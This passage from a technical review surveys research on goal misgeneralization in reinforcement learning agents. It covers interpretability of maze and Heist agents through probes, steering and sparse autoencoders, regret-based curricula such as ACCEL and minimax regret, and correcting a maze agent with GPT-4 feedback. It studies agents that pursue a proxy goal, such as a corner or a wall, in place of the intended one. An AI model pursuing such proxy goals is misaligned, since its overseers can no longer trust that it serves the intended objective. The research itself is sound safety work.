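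The maze agent was one of several sources of this method. Turner and colleagues describe earlier work that used optimization to find steering vectors for language models, and a similar method that another group developed independently to make models more truthful. The maze work contributed an unusually clear case because observers can see which way the mouse turns, whereas deciding whether a text has become "nicer" takes judgement.

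Researchers used steering widely by 2026, but it was still unreliable. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.4 million steered responses from three small language models and found average success rates of between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and method. These averages covered a range of steering strengths, many of them too weak to have an effect or so strong that the text became incoherent. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts.

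## Agents with several goals and other ways of reading them

The maze network steered towards two things, but its training never required it to handle them in a set order. A Heist agent has to collect its keys in order, so it always needs a way to tell which object comes next. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, looked for that mechanism in one trained agent. Its author summarized the results in the forum post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*.

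The agent used the small five-layer design from the CoinRun study and averaged 9.99 points out of 10 after about 800 million time steps of training with PPO. The author had hoped to study how the agent compares targets, but it hardly seemed to compare them. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object at the end of each arm (a blue, green or red key, or the gem), it went for the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem. Keys are useless in a maze without locks, so this is a mild case of the behaviour Langosco and colleagues saw in Keys and Chests.

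### The same path with four different objects

To see how the network represents its target, the author built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and an object at the end of one arm. The agent walked to the object once, and at every step the author made four versions of the image, each with a different object at the end of the arm, and recorded the network's activations for all four. The maze and the agent's position were identical across versions, so any difference in the activations came from the object.

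The author then averaged each channel over all its positions and plotted the averages across the walk. The same channels were active for all four objects, including the blue key and the gem, but at a different level for each. The four curves ran roughly parallel, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the second-to-last convolutional layer and 0.931 in the last.

Those correlations are weak evidence about the encoding. The four images at each step differ only in one small object, and much of a channel's average depends on the maze and the agent's position, so the curves would probably move together whatever the encoding. The steady gap between the curves is more informative. It shows that the object changes the activations, though it doesn't show that later layers use the change to pick a target.

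The author also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a layer's activations. One set predicted the agent's current target, and another predicted the direction it should move in. Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

| Layer | Target (%) | Direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| Second convolutional | 96.6 | 42.7 |
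| Second-to-last convolutional | 99.3 | 63.6 |
| Last convolutional | 97.6 | 51.7 |
| First dense | 87.5 | 62.9 |
| Second dense | 76.8 | 67.3 |
| Third dense | 20.4 | 21.1 |

The author interprets this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers work out how to get there. The first stage is well supported, but the evidence for the second is weaker because the probes decode direction almost as well from the second-to-last convolutional layer as from any dense layer.

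The scores at or below chance in the first layer and the third dense layer, at the two ends of the table, more likely reflect a problem with the probes than missing information. Thirteen single channels in the first layer detected the blue key, the red key or the gem, most of them with more than 90% accuracy by the author's count, and a probe with access to the whole layer could use those channels. The third dense layer feeds the action probabilities of an agent that almost never fails, so the direction should be readable there. The first-layer detectors also mean that the network has channels for particular objects, though not in the later layers.

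### Zeroing part of the maze

During an episode, the average activation of many channels jumped each time the agent picked up an object. In one channel of the last convolutional layer, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end. When the author mapped the activations onto the maze, the strongly negative ones lay along the passages the agent still had to visit. After the agent collected an object, the activations around it went to nearly zero. The author calls this spatial gating.

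To test whether these patterns guide the agent, the author went back to the cross-shaped maze and held the activations at zero in the regions covering three of the four arms. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the fourth arm every time. When the author shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions whatever they contained, so the edit acts on places rather than particular objects.

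The author then removed channels from the edit one at a time to find how few were needed. Zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of a region every time, and leaving out one of those 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

This is the best evidence in the thesis, because it is a causal intervention and zero is a value these channels often take in normal play. The post describes negative activations both as marking areas worth visiting and as suppressing objects whose turn has not come. The result favors the first description. If negative activations suppressed an object, zeroing them should have attracted the agent to it, but it had the opposite effect.

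In the CoinRun version of this design, however, each layer replaces negative values with zero before passing them on. If the Heist network does the same, −12.6 and 0 have the same effect on later layers, so the edit must work by erasing positive activations in the same regions. Zeroing only the negative values would settle whether this is the case. Spatial gating also only partly solves the original puzzle, because a map of everywhere the agent still has to go doesn't explain why it goes to the blue key first.

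### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level of activation encodes the target, shifting every activation in a layer by the same amount might change the target. Tests in the cross-shaped maze used a range of offsets. Without an offset, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of runs. Adding 4.8 throughout the last convolutional layer made it go to the green key first in 94% of runs, and it still navigated competently. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but in only 52% of runs.

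Offsets worked in the other convolutional layers too. In the second layer, an offset of just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs. The gem was hardest to reach with offsets in the later layers (3% at best in the last one), but an offset in the first layer sent the agent there half the time. Steering vectors of the kind that worked on the maze agent were far less effective in Heist.

The author proposes that activations rise as the agent collects things, so adding a positive number imitates a later stage of the game, when blue is done and green is next. This fits the switch to green but not the switch to red, because red comes last among the keys and should need a larger positive offset, not a negative one. The author is unsure why subtraction has this effect and suggests some kind of wraparound.

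The author also warns that an offset may redirect the agent through a mechanism that the network does not normally use, even though the effect is reliable. It was impossible to predict which offset would produce which target, and each figure above is the best from a sweep. The experiment shows that the agent's target is easy to change without damaging its ability to navigate, but it is weaker evidence about how the agent chooses a target when nobody interferes.

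Most of these results come from one saved version of one network. The gating pattern appeared in other saved versions, but the roles of individual channels drifted. Separate training runs could differ more than these versions do. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, a study of similarly trained agents that follow instructions in a 3D game, found that agents about equally good at familiar tasks could behave very differently in unfamiliar ones. In one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%.

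The maze agent had channels that tracked the cheese. The Heist author suggests that networks may develop a different strategy when they have several targets. The number of targets could explain the difference between the two agents, but the maze network was also deeper and learned a different game, which could also explain it.

### Does a sparse autoencoder find a feature for each object?

A channel that responds to four objects might still carry four separate features. Networks can store more features than they have channels by representing each feature as a different combination of channels, which is called superposition. Looking at one channel at a time would then show several features mixed together.

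A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes in a set of activations h and computes a longer list of features z, none of them negative and, ideally, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations as a sum ĥ, in which each feature zᵢ contributes its own fixed direction dᵢ. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features. The length of dᵢ appears in the penalty because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by making every zᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long.

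The author trained five such autoencoders on each of the last two convolutional layers, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. When an agent ran on the reconstructed activations, its performance was 99.6% of the original for one layer and 102% for the other.

For the test, the author put all four objects in a forked maze, fixed one feature at a chosen value in a single location, and recorded where the agent went. Single features could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on the value, just as single channels did. If the network had a separate feature for each object, each feature should have redirected the agent to only one. The author concludes that the shared channels are how the network works, not a side effect of superposition.

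The conclusion may be right, but this test doesn't establish it. An autoencoder can rebuild 32 channels perfectly by copying them, using 64 of its 128 features, one for the positive part of each channel and one for the negative part. The author found that the features behaved just like the original channels, as copies would, so one would need to know how many features were active at a time before drawing the conclusion. The author also points out that most of the successful redirections required values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

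Autoencoders have found readable features in at least one other game. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie studied a small agent that plays *Ms. Pac-Man*, using an autoencoder with 2,048 features, at most 50 of which could be active at once. One feature was active when the character was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it made the agent less likely to turn back. The autoencoder was applied to the last layer before the output, so DuPlessie could directly calculate the feature's effect on each action.

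However, about 80% of the features never became active in 1,000 games. Up to 50 features can be active at once, so the remaining 410 or so are each active up to about 12% of the time on average. DuPlessie considers features that are active more than 10% of the time unlikely to be interpretable. The readable features are hand-picked examples, and it is unclear how typical they are.

A less subjective measure would help. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which analyses an agent that chooses shapes and buckets, uses precision:

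Prec(j, c) = P(c = 1 | zⱼ > 0)

Precision is the share of feature j's activations that occur when concept c applies. A Heist feature that was active only when the blue key was the next target would have a precision of 1 for that concept.

### Reading heat maps of a maze agent

Other researchers have visualised what the network computes instead of editing it. A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it affects an output, such as the probability of moving right. Trim and Grayston (2024) made such maps for a maze network from Langosco's group in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

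With the cheese in the bottom left, the map highlighted the mouse and a broad area in the top right, but the cheese only slightly. The agent moved right with a probability of 69%. In another maze, where the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top right, it again moved away from the cheese. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the agent was treating the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese, so they started the mouse in the corner. If that were the case, the agent should have moved left towards the cheese, but it gave that direction a probability of less than 10%.

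The new starting position ruled out the idea, which the heat map could not have done. In the maze with equal distances, Trim and Grayston describe the saliency near the cheese as high and then, a few sentences later, as minimal. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They turned such explanations into predictions about what an agent would do if the game changed, tested them on Atari games, and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting ideas than for confirming them.

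Trim and Grayston also looked at individual channels in an early layer of the second block. They saw none that picked out the cheese, and first guessed that the agent had learned to ignore it. That guess must be wrong if later channels in their network track the cheese, as they do in the similar network Mini and colleagues studied, because later channels can get the cheese's position only from earlier layers.

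Their other method shows how a person inspecting channels one by one could miss it. They treated each position in a layer as a point with one coordinate per channel (64 in the first layer) and grouped similar points. The first layer's groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners, although no single channel there had stood out for the mouse or the cheese. The method worked much less well in the layer with the cheese channels, halfway through the network, where one algorithm put nearly every point either into one large group or into a group of its own. They observed this in only a handful of mazes and did not edit the network.

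### Comparing heat maps across CoinRun agents

Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, used heat maps to compare five kinds of CoinRun agent. Three of them received a curiosity bonus, which is larger when the agent reaches situations that a separate network predicts badly. The maps for one of these, ICM, covered 37.6% of the image, compared with 31.5% for PPO and 28.1% for DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. Pandey concludes that curiosity gives agents broader attention and better internal representations.

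The evidence for this is weak. Each agent trained on 10 levels for a million time steps, far less than the first CoinRun agents. ICM scored best on every measure in the main comparison, but PPO and another curiosity agent earned the most reward in the game, so broad heat maps did not coincide with the best play.

The measurements of "internal representations" have a more basic problem. Pandey trained a separate autoencoder on the images each agent collected rather than on the agent's activations. A sharp reconstruction therefore shows that those images were easy to compress, but it is not direct evidence of what the agent's own network represents.

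### Sorting an agent's behaviour into skills

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, studied whether agents group situations in ways that a person would recognize. They used CoinRun, Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper. They extended PPO with a small network that places each image on a flat map, keeping images close together if the agent's features for them are similar. A second component divides the map into eight clusters. Both are trained along with the agent, and adding them left its scores about the same.

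In Ninja, one cluster contained small jumps in the middle of a level, and another contained walks along a ledge before a jump to a higher ledge. Fifteen people each watched clips, sorted by cluster, from two of three games, none of which was CoinRun. They rated whether the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, matched the researchers' description, and helped in understanding the agent. Average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5.

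Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents form such groups by themselves. But the added components also change the agent's features during training, and the researchers say that this makes the clusters denser. When they plotted an ordinary PPO agent's features from CoinRun, no clear clusters appeared. The ratings show that people can understand the clusters of an agent trained to have them. Even this finding would be more convincing if people had also rated clips sorted at random, because people tend to agree with a description they have just read.

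The player in Ninja scores by touching a mushroom at the far right. In this work, the agent entered the cluster for approaching the mushroom when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not it could see a mushroom. In one episode, it stayed in that cluster while walking back and forth on a ledge for a long time, with the wall in view but no mushroom. This resembles the CoinRun critic that had wrongly learned to value the end wall. However, the evidence comes from a few hand-picked episodes, and nobody moved the mushroom or removed the wall to check.

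### Simulating the game to study agents with memory

All these methods examine one image at a time, or one layer's response to it. This is a limitation for agents with memory, such as the Sokoban agents other researchers have studied, because what an agent saw many steps ago can affect what it does now. Even if an agent has no memory, its actions change what it sees next. Researchers can use gradients to trace an output back through the layers of a network, but not through the game, because the game's code is not differentiable.

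Chiswick, Braun and colleagues proposed replacing the game with a neural network that imitates it. Lee Sharkey presented the proposal in a talk, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*. The team, which included Langosco, trained a generator to produce realistic sequences of CoinRun play. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes the approach in more detail. The trained agent, with its weights frozen, chooses actions and receives the next simulated image from the generator. Gradients can then flow backwards through both the agent and the generator.

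A list of numbers determines each simulated episode, and the researchers adjust it until the episode has a property they choose. They generated episodes where the value estimate was high, where it fell sharply, where the agent took a particular series of actions, or where one of its memory units was strongly active. An earlier method, in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), could generate only single images this way. Generating episodes where the value estimate drops suddenly is a way to look for failures that the estimate did not predict, without waiting for one to occur in play.

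Most single memory units were hard to interpret. Combinations of units that tended to be active together were easier, and one seemed to represent buzzsaws. To test this, whenever the agent's memory moved in the buzzsaw direction, the researchers moved it in the direction for boxes instead, which are safe to land on. According to *Saliency as causality*, the agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. This is the right kind of test, but the draft has a placeholder where the statistics should be, so the size of the effect is unknown.

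The simulator is also an approximation. The researchers removed CoinRun's backgrounds to make the game easier to imitate, and simulated play sometimes continued after the character had taken the coin. The agent always took its most probable action in the simulation, so anything it does only occasionally is left out. CaveFlyer, where movement is more complicated, seemed too difficult for a simulator of this size, though the researchers never finished training one for it and expected newer designs to do better.

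## Choosing training levels by regret

Moving the coin in 2% of training levels made CoinRun agents much better at pursuing it, but the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position. A more general remedy would be an algorithm that finds informative levels by itself during training. The methods that attempt this began as a way to help agents learn more from a fixed set of Procgen levels.

### Replaying levels the critic gets wrong

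An agent that trains on levels picked at random spends much of its time on levels it has already mastered or has no chance of solving. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, proposed choosing levels by how much the agent could still learn from them. After each episode, their method gives the level a score

S = (1/T) · Σₜ |Aₜ|

where T is the number of time steps and Aₜ is the estimated advantage at step t, or how much better or worse things went than the critic had predicted. Before the next episode, the program either picks a level the agent has not yet played or replays an old one, favouring high scores. Replays become more common as fewer unplayed levels remain.

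The score is low for levels the agent has mastered, where the reward arrives as predicted, and for levels it always fails, where the critic has learned to predict failure. It is higher for levels the agent solves only some of the time, because the critic is then often wrong. As the agent improves, it starts to solve some harder levels occasionally and their scores rise, so training gets harder without anyone having to rate the levels by difficulty.

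To choose a level to replay, the method ranks old levels by score and gives the level at rank k a weight of (1/k)^(1/β). Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.1 on Procgen, so the second-ranked level has a weight of 1/2¹⁰, about a thousandth of the top level's. This rule nearly always picks the top level, whose score changes once the agent has replayed it. The scores of levels the agent hasn't played recently go out of date, so the method makes a tenth of its replay choices based on how long ago the agent last played each level. Agents improved only when the method used both criteria.

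With 200 easy-mode levels, the method raised scores on new levels by an average of 28% over PPO with randomly chosen levels, about as much as the image-augmentation method UCB-DrAC did. Combining the two methods raised scores by 76% over the same baseline. A few games account for much of these averages. The BigFish score rose from 3.7 to 10.9, which contributes about 12 of the 28 percentage points. CoinRun rose from 8.6 to 8.8 and Heist from 2.8 to 2.9, while Maze stayed at 5.5.

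Choosing levels by this score might also miss those that could correct a wrong goal, such as CoinRun levels with displaced coins. If the agent always ran past the coin, an accurate critic would predict no reward, and the level would score close to zero even though the agent still had to learn to collect the coin.

### From prediction errors to regret

Regret picks out such a level. For a policy π on a level θ, it is

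G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. If a displaced coin is worth 1 and the agent always runs past it, the regret is 1, however accurate the critic is. On a level that nobody could solve, the regret is zero.

Regret-based unsupervised environment design sets an algorithm, the adversary, to find levels where the agent's regret is high, and trains the agent on them. The aim is a policy that achieves

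min_π max_θ G(π; θ)

The inner maximum is a policy's regret on its worst level. The objective is called minimax regret because training is meant to find the policy that minimizes this maximum.

An adversary that looked only for levels with low returns would work badly, because impossible levels give the lowest returns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports a test of this in a game where a mouse has to reach cheese in a maze. For most training mixes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in around 80% of the levels the adversary kept, and the agents did not learn to play even ordinary levels.

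The best possible return on a level is usually unknown, so practical methods have to estimate regret. PAIRED (2020) trains two agents and a level generator. It estimates regret as one agent's return minus the other's, and uses that estimate as the generator's reward. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that in a racing game PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit one of the agents.

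They adapted Prioritized Level Replay instead. Their robust version scores levels by estimated regret. The agent now learns only from replays, and its first play of a level is used only to score that level.

Training on random levels pulls an agent towards doing well on average, which is a reason to discard that experience. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound for a Nash equilibrium, a state where neither the agent nor the adversary could do better by changing only its own behaviour. If a share q of the training is on random levels and returns span a range B, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest possible by at most 2Bq. With returns between 0 and 1, training on 10% random levels allows an excess of 0.2. Training on 50% allows an excess of 1, which is no guarantee because regret cannot be more than 1. Discarding all experience from random levels reduces the excess to zero.

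ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes new levels from old ones. It randomly edits levels the agent has just replayed, for example by adding or removing a wall, and keeps the edited levels with high estimated regret. A rare but useful level can therefore lead to a group of similar ones.

| Method | Where levels come from | What the agent learns from |
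|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Fixed generator | Every level |
| Prioritized Level Replay | Fixed generator | New levels, and replays with large prediction errors |
| PAIRED | Trained generator | Every level |
| Robust replay | Fixed generator | Replays with high estimated regret |
| ACCEL | Fixed generator and edits | Replays with high estimated regret |

The guarantees for robust replay and ACCEL apply only at an equilibrium, and nothing ensures that training reaches one.

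### Why a high average return permits a proxy goal

Researchers had used these methods to speed up learning and make skills more robust. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked whether the methods also prevent agents from learning the wrong goals.

The formal setting has an intended goal, a proxy goal and a set of levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, so training on it never penalizes the proxy. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible. The share of distinguishing levels is α during training and rises to β afterwards.

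The definitions allow for real training runs, which find only a nearly optimal policy, one whose average return is within some ε of the best. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a policy pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss during training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, the policy counts as nearly optimal. After training, it falls more than βC short of the best return. For example, if β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the shortfall is more than 0.72.

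The table compares two agents in an example maze game where reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and the cheese is in the corner in all but 1 of every 1,000 levels. One agent always goes to the corner. The other goes for the cheese but fails 0.2% of the time on any level.

| Agent | Average return in training | Regret, cheese in the corner | Regret, cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |
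| Goes for the cheese, slightly clumsy | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Ignoring the rare levels lowers average return by only 0.001, so the agent with the wrong goal has the higher average, but its worst-case regret is 500 times worse.

Minimax regret removes the loophole because it limits regret on every level. A perfect policy that can see the whole level has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, so its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels. This holds for any α and doesn't require knowing the proxy goal. If the adversary finds levels with slightly less than the maximum regret, the guarantee weakens by the difference.

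The theorem about average return shows that a wrong goal is possible but not that it is likely, because it doesn't account for what networks learn easily. A policy with low regret on every level is one that plays every level well, so the theorem about regret nearly restates the definition and doesn't address the hard part, which is finding such a policy.

The guarantee is also weaker for a game like CoinRun, where the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose two levels look the same at the start but need opposite first moves. No policy can be best on both, so some regret is unavoidable. If the unavoidable regret is 0.4 on the adversary's worst mix of levels and 0.1 on the levels the agent meets later, the agent may have 0.3 more regret than necessary on the later ones. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes how this can stall training. Once the agent reaches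 the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary offers only levels where no improvement is possible, even if the agent could still improve on others. The paper proposes a refined objective to address this problem.

### Three small games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three games based on those of Langosco's group. A mouse moves on a 13-by-13 grid, where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent receives a map of each type of object instead of a colour image, so it can always see the whole level.

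In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to go to the top left corner, and distinguishing levels have the cheese in a random place. Cheese on a Dish adds a dish to the maze. The cheese and dish share a square on ordinary levels but not on distinguishing ones, and reaching either one ends the episode. Keys and Chests has 3 keys and 10 chests on ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests on distinguishing ones.

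The researchers compared domain randomization with robust replay and ACCEL. All three methods used PPO and a network based on IMPALA. The agents trained for 200 million time steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, with three to eight runs per setting. The generator produced distinguishing levels at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the researchers also tried 0% and 100%.

They estimated regret in two ways. The first was to subtract the agent's current average return on a level from the best return it had ever achieved there. The second was to calculate the best possible return exactly, which meant finding the shortest path to the cheese in the mazes and trying all 21,600 orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests in Keys and Chests.

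The team then plotted each agent's average return on 256 distinguishing levels. In two of the three games, agents trained with domain randomization had low returns unless about 10% of their training levels were distinguishing. In the third, Cheese on a Dish, they needed only about 1%. In CoinRun 2% was enough, so the share an agent needs evidently depends on the game. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method avoided the wrong goal when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, and some avoided it at lower shares.

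ACCEL with the exact calculation did best. It avoided the wrong goal in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 1 in 100,000. Robust replay with the sampled estimate was the least reliable regret-based method overall.

These failures came from learning the wrong goal rather than from a lack of skill, since on distinguishing levels the agents with low returns still reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. With one exception, in Keys and Chests, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, as the methods intend.

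Because the regret-based runs took about twice as long, the team used Cheese on a Dish to test whether domain randomization just needed more time. When 1 level in 1,000 was distinguishing, agents trained by domain randomization gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

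The researchers made the dish easier to learn than the cheese by giving the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, all the methods, including domain randomization, were somewhat resistant to the wrong goal even when distinguishing levels were rare. The comparison in this game therefore depends on a bias the researchers introduced, although the extra copies hurt domain randomization much more than they hurt the regret-based methods.

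### Where the regret methods failed

Every regret-based method except ACCEL with the exact regret calculation failed in at least some of the games when the share of distinguishing levels was too low. Agents that did well on average could still fail on particular levels. When the team moved the cheese to each of 122 squares in one maze, some agents fetched it from most squares but not all.

The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than domain randomization. The estimate relies on the agent having achieved a high return on the level at least once. A distinguishing level has only 3 chests, so an agent that hoards keys is unlikely to open them all quickly by chance.

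Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the agent always opens one of the three chests on a distinguishing level. Its best return so far and its average return are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 2. On an ordinary level, it usually opens three chests and sometimes two, for an average of 2.6. Its best return is 3, so the estimated regret is 0.4, which is correct. The adversary would keep the ordinary level and drop the one that could correct the agent. ACCEL's copying of levels seems to worsen this, because it fills the adversary's store with variations on ordinary levels.

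### Levels that nobody generates

A regret-based method cannot train an agent on a level that never appears. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change walls and move the mouse but could not separate the cheese from the corner or the dish, so ACCEL also failed when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. In a further experiment, the researchers let the edits put the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal even though the original generator still produced no distinguishing levels.

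The standard CoinRun generator also produces no distinguishing levels. Robust replay could search all 4 billion of its seeds without finding a displaced coin, so someone would first have to write a generator or an editing tool that can move coins. With regret-based training, developers don't need to know in advance which feature matters or how often to vary it. They still have to make that feature variable, which is most of the difficulty Shah and colleagues pointed out.

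The reward must also be correct on the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that, in a messier task than CoinRun, the unusual situations that separate two goals are also the ones designers are least likely to have considered when writing the reward.

They also argue that the approach could keep working as AI becomes more capable, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or building situations that expose a wrong goal. That seems plausible for the search, but a more capable adversary would not help with a faulty reward, because it calculates regret from that same reward.

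### Why regret is hard to estimate

Most research in this area uses one of two estimates, which Jiang and colleagues describe. Positive value loss is the average of the advantages over an episode, with negative ones counted as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, is

(1/T) · Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever had on the level and V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate at step t. The sampled estimate in the three small games is similar, but it uses the agent's measured return in place of the critic's estimate.

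Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested which levels these scores favour in *No Regrets*. They used a simulated robot that finds its way to a goal with distance sensors, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates, from never solved to always solved. An ideal score would be highest for levels that the agent solves sometimes. MaxMC did not correlate with this property, but correlated slightly with the success rate itself. Positive value loss correlated weakly with the property, but varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as useful ones. The team suspects that the critic causes the problem, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot predict its return well.

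The problem seems to lie in the estimates of regret, not in regret as an objective. Agents did well when Rutherford and colleagues gave the algorithm only solvable levels and scored each one by its failure rate, which is close to true regret in this task. The same score performed poorly when unsolvable levels were mixed in, so the method is impractical because it requires knowing which levels are solvable.

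Their method, Sampling for Learnability, replaces regret with p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels the agent always or never solves. In the robot task and a standard maze game, agents trained this way did better on their worst levels than agents trained with robust replay or ACCEL.

This does not make learnability a good remedy for wrong goals. If an agent runs past a displaced coin worth 1, we can work out the level's scores from their definitions, ignoring discounting and assuming that the critic is accurate.

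| Score | Agent never gets the coin | Agent gets it once in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| True regret | 1 | 0.99 |
| MaxMC | 0 | About 0.99 after the first success |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0 in most episodes |
| Learnability | 0 | About 0.01 |

If the agent never gets the coin, the level rates as worthless for training on all three practical scores. A single lucky success is enough to correct the MaxMC score, which may explain why a similar estimate worked in the small mazes, where a mouse can stumble on the cheese. In Keys and Chests, a high return takes several correct steps in a row, so luck is not enough. A critic that wrongly values the end wall, as CoinRun's did, would also lower the MaxMC score of the levels that matter, those where the coin is away from the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a defence against wrong goals.

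Training a separate agent to find the best return avoids relying on luck, but it takes a lot of compute. FARR, a method from 2022, trains a new policy with PPO for every level whose regret it measures. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with a fixed compute budget, estimating regret more accurately means using fewer levels.

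### Newer estimates and larger levels

Estimating regret was still an open problem in 2026. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) argues that both standard estimates favour levels that are too easy, since a high score depends on the agent doing well at least once. The paper's alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage, is based on chances the agent wasted. For example, the critic's estimate might be 0.2 at the start of an episode, rise to 0.9 when the agent stands beside an open door, and fall to 0.3 after it wanders off. If the critic is right and the game has no randomness, a better policy could have earned at least 0.9 from the start, so the regret is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The full method averages a smoothed version of this calculation over the episode.

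The team tested the new estimate in mazes with a key and a locked door. On most random levels, the agent can ignore the key because an open route leads to the goal. On a small fraction, the door blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch the key first. These rare levels act like distinguishing levels because ignoring the key fails only on them. Robust replay did extremely poorly on them with either standard estimate and much better with the new one. Learnability also did poorly.

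Mead and colleagues measured whether agents could solve the mazes, not which goal they pursued. Their regret estimate may be less useful when an agent has learned the wrong goal. It sets the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible levels, but this would also exclude levels where the agent always ignores the coin. Even without that rule, the estimated regret would be zero if the critic correctly predicted that the agent would ignore the coin.

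When the team enlarged the key mazes from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, robust replay and ACCEL fell well behind, even with the new estimate, because random generation and random edits seldom produced a level that required the key. A trained generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it did substantially better. It receives separate feedback on each part of the maze, so it can learn which parts caused the agent trouble. Training took about four times as long. The method also requires knowing which part of a level the agent is looking at, which is much harder to work out in a 3D game or for a real robot.

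## Correcting a wrong goal with feedback or outside help

Choosing levels by regret can correct a wrong goal only if some levels distinguish it from the intended goal and the reward is correct on those levels. Other researchers have tried other sources of information about the intended goal, such as a language model, a person or a second agent that already pursues it.

### A language model's preferences about the maze agent

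In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to supervise a maze agent. As in the experiments by Langosco's group, the cheese was always in a region around the top right corner during training and could be anywhere during testing. The researchers assumed that developers can run the agent in more varied mazes but have no reward signal there. If they had one, they could train the agent on those mazes.

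The agent first trained on the game's own reward for 50 million time steps. The researchers then showed GPT-4 recorded episodes, written out as grids of digits, and asked it how the agent might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's answer mentioned that the cheese could not be told apart from its location.

Next, the researchers ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, recorded 158 episodes and formed 1,800 pairs of episodes from mazes of equal size. GPT-4 chose the better episode in each pair. It picked the second one shown 56% of the time and the first 43%, so the researchers asked GPT-4 about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

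They used these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores each step of an episode. If S₁ and S₂ are the total scores of two episodes, the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first is

e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂)

so a lead of 2 points corresponds to about 88%. The agent then returned to its original mazes for the last 25 million time steps with the reward

R′ = λ·R_model + (1 − λ)·R_game

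where λ = 1 replaces the game's reward entirely.

With λ = 1, the agent still earned the maximum on its training mazes. On test mazes with a cheese region of size 2 to 7 or 9, it scored higher than an agent trained only on the game's reward. It scored about the same in three other cases. The gain was largest at size 4. With λ = 0.5, there was no gain for regions smaller than 4.

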